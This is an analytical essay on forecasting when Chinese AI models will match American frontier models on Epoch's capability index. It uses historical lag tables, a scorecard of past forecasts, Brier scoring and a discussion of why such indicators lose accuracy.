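A forecaster can estimate when a Chinese model will reach a given level without using anything Chinese laboratories publish, by adding the usual delay to the date an American model first reached it. GPT-5.5 Pro was the first model to score 160 on the ECI, on 23 April 2026. Adding Epoch's average delay of seven months gives 23 November 2026 for the first Chinese model to do so. Epoch's shortest and longest delays, four and 14 months, give a range from 23 August 2026 to 23 June 2027.

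The starting date is uncertain because it depends on the version of the index. In an earlier version, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, just below the threshold. Under that version, Claude Fable 5 would have been the first model to reach it, on 9 June, and the forecast would move to 9 January 2027, with a range from 9 October 2026 to 9 August 2027.

Epoch's average is also not quite the right number to add. As scaling01 explains, it looks backwards, to when the American frontier was where China is now. A forecaster needs the forward-looking gap, the time China will take to get to where the Americans are now. The two are about equal if both countries improve at the same steady pace, and they diverge if either speeds up. The forward-looking gap for past levels follows directly from Epoch's scores:

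| ECI level | First American model | First Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | Qwen2-72B, 7 June 2024 | 451 days |
| 130 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 189 days |
| 135 | o1-preview and o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| 140 | o1, 17 December 2024 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, 28 May 2025 | 162 days |
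| 145 | o3, 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, 6 November 2025 | 204 days |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 243 days |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 217 days |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | None by mid-August 2026 | – |

The median lag is 204 days, which would mean the first Chinese model reaches 160 on 13 November 2026. After R1, the lags rose for three steps in a row and then fell slightly with Kimi K3, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China was catching up ever faster.

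The table also shows how well the simple forecast would have done if it had always used the median of the lags completed by the day the American model came out. In 2024 the only completed lag was GPT-4's 451 days, so the forecasts for levels 130, 135 and 140 would have been roughly nine to eleven months too late. The next three would have been too early by 15, 68 and 28 days, an average error of about five weeks.

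So a method that needs no knowledge of Chinese, no code and no contacts has recently been accurate to within five weeks. That is hard to beat, though it rests on three cases and on scores that Epoch has since revised. The measured lag also depends on which score levels are chosen. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 144.99 in September 2025, and another hundredth of a point would have cut the lag for level 145 from 204 days to 166.

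The simple forecast does not predict which company will reach the next level first. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have each been first to at least one of the seven levels. An indicator that identified the next company to do so would add information even if it did not improve the forecast of the date.

### Sentinel's 73%

In early summer 2026, before Kimi K3 came out, the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance (range 65% to 80%) that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027. The end of that month is 342 days after GPT-5.5 Pro came out, and six of the seven lags in the table (86%) were shorter than that. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common correction for small samples, lowers that share to 78%.

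Sentinel's estimate was thus slightly more cautious than the record alone implies. A member of the group explained that Chinese models would reach this level if the trend continued, but that a shortage of chips could stop it. The possible shortage is a reason to estimate lower than the record implies. Chinese sources such as Liang Wenfeng's talk to investors are directly relevant to the shortage, though the forecast doesn't show that anyone at Sentinel used them.

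A forecast like this should change over time. By 8 December, 229 days had passed since GPT-5.5 Pro. If no Chinese model had reached 160 on the ECI by then, only two of the seven past lags, 243 and 451 days, would be longer than that, and only the shorter would meet the deadline, so the chance would be nearer 50%. However, a Chinese model may already have reached 160. MiniMax-M4 is three points ahead of Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 was 2.7 points short of 160 on the ECI. The two scales don't convert one to one, so this shows only that it is possible.

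scaling01 made a more elaborate forecast by fitting straight lines to the scores. The line for China as a whole reaches 161, the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, on 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. But the line for Moonshot alone gets there on 23 December 2026 and the one for Z.ai on 31 December. A country can't arrive ten weeks after its own fastest laboratory, so at least one of these lines must be wrong. The difference is larger than the average error of the simple forecast in its last three cases.

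### The record since 2023

Few forecasts of Chinese AI give a date and a clear outcome. The annual report State of AI made one that does. It predicted that a Chinese laboratory would take the lead on a major leaderboard and said it would grade its own prediction in October 2026. A vaguer forecast came from Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of a company that tests AI, who told NDTV in summer 2026 that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk from ten months to four and "soon there won't be a gap at all".

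The table collects these with forecasts from earlier sections. "Open" means that the deadline has not passed and the outcome is not yet clear.

| Made | Forecast | What happened | Result | Chinese sources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding: China is not "poised to surge ahead" | No Chinese model has led the ECI | Hit, but undated | Yes |
| 2024 | OpenAI: four to six months ahead of competitors | R1 came 130 days after o1-preview | Hit | No sign of any |
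| March 2025 | Sina: DeepSeek's R2 on 17 March | No release | Miss | Yes |
| April 2025 | Chinese post: R2 is imminent | V4, 364 days later | Miss | Yes |
| 2025 | State of AI: a Chinese lead on a major leaderboard | Top five overall, first in some coding rankings | Miss on overall rankings | No sign of any |
| Early 2026 | Press: DeepSeek V4 in mid-February | 24 April | Miss | Unnamed insiders |
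| January 2026 | Lin Junyang: at most a 20% chance of a Chinese leader in three to five years | – | Open | An insider's own view |
| April 2026 | Sentinel: an open model at the level of Mythos, on average by 15 December 2026 | Best open model at 157 in August, against about 161 | Open | No sign of any |
| Summer 2026 | Sentinel: 73% for a Chinese model at 160 by March 2027 | None by mid-August | Open | No sign of any |
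| July 2026 | scaling01: a Chinese model at 161 by 7 March 2027 | None by mid-August | Open | No |
| Summer 2026 | Padmanabhuni: soon no gap at all | An 18-point gap in December | Miss so far | No sign of any |

The list is not a fair sample, because people remember spectacular misses and forecasters who were right like to be quoted. Still, the forecasts about the size of the gap did well, while those about a particular model's release date or China drawing level did badly. Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend heavily on its wording. State of AI's prediction could be judged correct on a generous reading, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 led a ranking of coding agents in June and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in a test of front-end coding in July.

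The claims that the gap had closed were also badly timed, coming just after Kimi K3 had cut it by almost three months in a day. Forecasters who extrapolate from the latest reading of such a measure will be too optimistic about China just after a Chinese release and too pessimistic after a run of American ones. The December alarm about the top ten could be too pessimistic for this reason. Price advantages can reverse as quickly. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in July, but by December Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost five times as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and scored 15 points lower.

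Using Chinese sources does not explain which forecasters did well. Two of the clearest misses, both about R2, began in Chinese and spread because people trusted them. CSET's 2022 survey of Chinese sources found two of the five leading developers at the time. Toner, Xiao and Ding knew Chinese sources well and were largely right, but they forecast that something would not happen, and a sceptic who knew no Chinese would have been just as right. OpenAI got the timing right but was surprised that the country was China. This is the only case in the table where reading Chinese would clearly have helped, since High-Flyer's 10,000 chips and Liang's plans were public by May 2023.

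### How to test an indicator fairly

A fair test needs an event that two people would score the same way. One workable definition of a capability jump is a model that raises the best Chinese ECI score by at least two points, or about seven weeks of frontier progress. Five models did so between January 2025 and mid-July 2026: R1, its May 2025 update, a Qwen3 model in July 2025, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3.

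Under this definition, a jump followed within 90 days on 56% of the days in that period. An analyst who predicted "a Chinese capability jump within three months" on random dates would have been right more often than not. The base rate for DeepSeek alone is 19%, so a forecaster who claims to have foreseen a Chinese jump should have named the laboratory.

The definition also has to name the version of the index. When Kimi K3 came out, scaling01 estimated its ECI at 158.3 from its Artificial Analysis score and at 155.5 from the first few benchmark results. Epoch later estimated 157.3, with a 90% interval from 154.7 to 159.7. That interval spans more than four months of progress, and no indicator can forecast a capability more precisely than we can measure it after release.

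The analyst then records each signal on the day it appears, with the laboratory, the event, the deadline and a probability. Somebody else should keep the list, and nobody should remove a signal because it looks silly later. Anyone who later extends a 90-day deadline to 100 days so that DeepSeek's MODEL1 code counts as a hit has to rescore every other signal too. The list also includes releases that had no signal, because an indicator that never fires produces no false alarms but misses every release.

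Probabilities make it possible to compare forecasters. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. Here is how Sentinel's 73% would compare with the 86% from the table of lags:

| | If a Chinese model reaches 160 by March 2027 | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, 73% | (1 − 0.73)² = 0.07 | (0 − 0.73)² = 0.53 |
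| Lag record, 86% | (1 − 0.86)² = 0.02 | (0 − 0.86)² = 0.74 |

The outcome of one question will not show who is the better forecaster. An indicator passes if adding it to the simple forecast lowers the average score over many questions. Comparing it with no forecast at all proves very little.

The main obstacle is the small number of cases. Suppose, as in section 1's invented example, that a signal is right 60% of the time when chance would give 30%. An analyst would need about 17 signals to have an 80% chance of distinguishing its accuracy from luck at the usual 5% significance threshold. At ten signals per 1,000 days, collecting them would take more than four and a half years. If the signal were right only 40% of the time, the analyst would need about 136 signals.

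Watching several laboratories at once produces test cases sooner, but their releases are not independent, because one holiday or chip shipment can change several schedules. Forecasting smaller events, such as any release by a named laboratory within 30 days, gives more cases, but governments care less about these events.

The value of reading Chinese needs a separate test. Two groups of forecasters would answer the same questions, one using the original documents and the other using machine translations. Both groups would also see the simple forecast. Otherwise, a difference between them might show only that one group had looked up the average lag.

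### Why indicators stop working

Even an indicator that passes can fail later, because it depends on what laboratories choose to publish. Epoch's estimates of training computation are less certain for closed Chinese models. Epoch is "confident" of its estimate for R1, whose weights anyone can download, and considers its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking "likely". Its estimate for Qwen3-Max, which is available only through Alibaba's service, is "speculative", and Epoch has none for the earlier Qwen2.5-Max. In 2026 Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, and that model was the best Chinese model on the ECI for a week that spring.

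Chinese laboratories still release open models, as Moonshot's November release shows, but some now announce a model before uploading its weights. Watching for uploads gave about a day's warning of DeepSeek-V3. However, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July, and Tencent promised the weights of Hy4 after releasing the model. Watching for uploads would have given no warning of either model.

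Published test scores lose their value in a different way, because laboratories choose what to test and train for the tests that people watch. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. scaling01 noticed that the list had no long-context, cybersecurity or serious mathematics tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs itself, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. An index is harder to train for when it gives more weight to private questions, and this may be one reason Chinese models fell in the Artificial Analysis ranking.

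The simple forecast will become less accurate too, because it counts from the day an American laboratory releases a model. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that American laboratories were holding back their best models that summer. If they hold models back more often, the measured gap will shrink without any Chinese progress.

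Other changes would lengthen the lag. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably explains part of the Chinese gains, and American companies are trying to block it. scaling01 could not say how large that part is, and lists other explanations, including that following is easier than leading. Huxiu adds that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1%, and that OpenAI has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. In May, Liang put the American advantage at 20 times. If American research is speeding up for these reasons, the next lag will be longer than past ones, and an analyst who reads Chinese engineers on chips and distillation might see this before it shows up in the average lag.
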